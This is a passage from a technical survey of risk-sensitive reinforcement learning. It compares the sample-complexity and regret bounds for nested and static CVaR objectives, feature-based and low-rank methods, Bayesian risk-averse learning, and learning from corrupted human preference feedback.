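*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) studies nested CVaR (which it calls iterated CVaR) for a learner that can sample any state and action from a simulator. A risk-neutral learner needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples to come within ε of the best expected return. Nested CVaR is generally harder, but the paper's lower bound equals the risk-neutral one when α is at least γ. With γ = 0.95, this requires α ≥ 0.95, which makes the objective almost risk-neutral. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) reports that, in the episodic setting, the known upper and lower regret bounds for nested CVaR match in their dependence on the number of episodes, K.

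The dependence on the horizon is a bigger problem. It is easiest to see in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026), which combines nested risk with features instead of a table. Ruszczyński and Zhang avoid the usual sampling bias by changing the objective to a "mini-batch" measure, the expected value of a risk measure applied to N draws. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the mini-batch measure, which is coherent if the original measure is.

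One example is the expected value of the worst of N draws. With N = 2, it weights the quantile at level u by 2(1 − u), so the weight falls from 2 at the worst outcome to 0 at the best. For lottery A, it gives −3.5 with N = 2 and about −24.7 with N = 4.

The learner describes each state-action pair by d non-negative features that sum to one. The theory assumes that the expected reward is linear in these features, and that the risk of the next step is an average of d unknown risk measures, weighted by the features. This makes the Q-values linear in the features. At each step, the learner observes N possible next states and continues from one of them, chosen at random. Before the next episode, it fits the coefficients of the Q-values by regression, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus for combinations of features it has rarely seen.

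For N ≥ 2, the regret is with high probability at most of order d^(3/2) H N^(H−1) √K. The exponential factor N^(H−1) comes from the largest factor c by which the risk measure can multiply the probability of a bad next state. The expected worst of N draws can multiply this probability by almost N, so an error in the value of a rare bad state can grow by a factor of almost N at every step back to the start. Over H steps, the bound therefore contains the sum 1 + c + c² + … + c^(H−1).

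| One-step objective | c | Sum for H = 8 | Sum for H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 90% mean, 10% worse of two draws | 1.1 | 11.4 | 57.3 |
| Half mean, half worse of two draws | 1.5 | 49.3 | 6,649 |
| Worse of two draws | 2 | 255 | 1,048,575 |

The number of episodes needed for a given average regret grows with the square of this sum, so in the last row each additional step roughly quadruples the number of episodes. For a mini-batch version of CVaR, c can be as large as the smaller of N and 1/α, which makes the bound useless for a cautious objective over a long horizon. The bound is much smaller for a mild objective. If the one-step measure is the mean minus κ times the expected shortfall below the mean, c is at most 1 + κ for any batch size.

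Ruszczyński and Zhang argue that exponential growth is unavoidable in general, citing a lower bound for the entropic risk measure. Because that bound is for a different measure, it does not show that their own factor is the smallest possible. Still, the growth has the same source as the pessimism of nested CVaR, which also compounds from step to step.

The method also needs a simulator, because a physical robot cannot take the same action N times from exactly the same state. Training is computationally demanding as well, because every regression reprocesses all earlier episodes. On a problem of assigning eight jobs to eight workers, Ruszczyński and Zhang recomputed the best actions for only about 1% of past batches at a time. With N = 1, which makes the objective risk-neutral, this roughly halved the training time over 5,000 episodes, with comparable results.

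### When the state space is too large for a table

For static CVaR, Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, give a guarantee that does not depend on the number of states. They assume that each transition probability is the product of two vectors with d entries, one for the current state and action and one for the next state:

P(s′|s,a) = ψ(s′) · φ(s,a).

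The learner knows only a finite set of candidates for these vectors, which includes the true ones. It fits the vectors by maximum likelihood, adds exploration bonuses and plans with a running budget, so this method is model-based too. It needs on the order of H⁷A²d⁴/(α²ε²) samples to come within ε of the best CVaR. Doubling the horizon can multiply this number by 128, and lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies it by 100. With tables, the same change in α multiplies the leading term by about 10.

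Model-free learning with features has firm guarantees mainly for evaluating a fixed policy. Köse and Ruszczyński (2021), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods with Markov Risk Measures*, represent the nested value of each state as a weighted sum of its features and learn the weights by temporal-difference updates. They prove that their methods converge with probability 1.

Ruszczyński and Yang (2023), in *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning*, apply the same kind of argument to more general function classes, and their version shows what it requires. After each Bellman update, the learner has to project the result back onto the functions it can represent. The projection minimizes the squared error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the long run. Measured with these weights, the update and projection together shrink distances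 if

γ √(1 + ϰ) < 1,

where ϰ is the largest relative change that the risk measure can make to any transition probability.

For nested CVaR with α of at most 0.5, ϰ can reach 1/α − 1, and the condition becomes γ < √α. This means γ must be below about 0.71 at α = 0.5 and below about 0.22 at α = 0.05, whereas a learner with a table needs only γ < 1. The condition for tables is weaker because its proof uses the largest error in any state, which a coherent risk measure cannot increase. The proof for the projected version uses an average error, and CVaR can put a lot of weight on a dangerous state that adds almost nothing to that average because the policy rarely visits it. Milder measures allow a larger γ, up to about 0.95 for the mean minus 0.1 times the expected shortfall below the mean.

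This proof does not extend directly to control with a deep network, for three reasons:

- The weights come from the long-run behaviour of one policy. A learner that improves its policy changes them, and an update that shrinks distances under one set of weights may not do so under another.
- The functions the learner can represent must form a closed convex set, so that the projection is unique and never increases distances. Weighted sums of fixed features meet this condition. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because the average of two networks' outputs may require a larger network.
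- The argument assumes that the learner finds the best fit at every iteration, which gradient steps on a network's weights do not guarantee.

The evidence for deep distributional agents and deep CVaR Q-learning is therefore experimental. Muni and colleagues expect that a network could take the budget as a continuous input, which would remove the grid, but they tested only tabular methods.

### Uncertain outcomes and an uncertain model

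The objectives so far guard against bad luck in an environment with fixed probabilities. A learner with little data also runs the risk of having the probabilities wrong. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to this second risk only. The learner has a posterior distribution over possible models θ, and its values satisfy

V(s) = max_a CVaR_α over θ of { r_θ(s,a) + γ E_θ[V(s′)] }.

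The expression inside the braces is an ordinary expectation over outcomes, so if the learner knows the probabilities of lottery A exactly, this objective values it at its mean of 25, although its CVaR at α = 0.5 is −14. If an action always pays the same amount, but the learner considers 0 and 20 equally likely to be that amount, the objective values the action at 0 instead of 10, even though neither model contains any randomness.

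More data reduces this kind of pessimism. Wang and Zhou derive its average size for a large sample and a fixed policy. At α = 0.1, it lowers the estimated value of the next state by about 1.75 standard errors. If that value has a standard deviation of 10, the penalty before discounting is about 1.75 after 100 visits to a state and 0.18 after 10,000. The effects of later steps add to this. The pessimism from CVaR over outcomes does not shrink this way, because the tail remains even when the learner knows the model perfectly.

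The objective also applies CVaR again at every step, which overstates the risk when the environment is unknown but fixed, as in the earlier example of the coin with unknown bias.

Wang and Zhou's algorithm plans with models sampled from the posterior, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps. But they measure regret against the highest expected return, so the learner ends up risk-neutral about outcomes. It therefore does not replace static or nested CVaR for a designer who wants to avoid rare disasters.

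### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Designers cannot always write down a reward. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that never observes numerical rewards. After each episode, the learner finds out only whether a person prefers its trajectory to a fixed reference trajectory. The reward is an unknown linear function of d features, and an adversary may reverse up to C of the K answers.

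The learner again maximizes static CVaR with a running budget, but it must compute the budget from estimated rewards. It chooses the most optimistic combination of reward function, starting budget and policy that fits the data. Before receiving the answer to a comparison, it gives that comparison less weight if the trajectory's features point in a direction on which it has little data, because a false answer would be most harmful there.

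When the transition probabilities are known, the leading terms of the regret bound are

(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where κ is now the smallest slope of the function that links reward differences to the probability of each answer. Honest answers are still random, and this noise costs a factor of 1/√α, as in the tabular bounds. False answers cost 1/α, because an adversary can concentrate the resulting error on the tail trajectories, which CVaR weights by up to 1/α. Moving from α = 1 to α = 0.05 raises the first term by a factor of about 4.5 and the second by 20.

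If the learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities, the bound gains a term of order (H/α)(SA + S√(AK)), so even the part that grows like √K then contains 1/α. In experiments with four kinds of attack, weighting the comparisons consistently lowered the robust method's regret.
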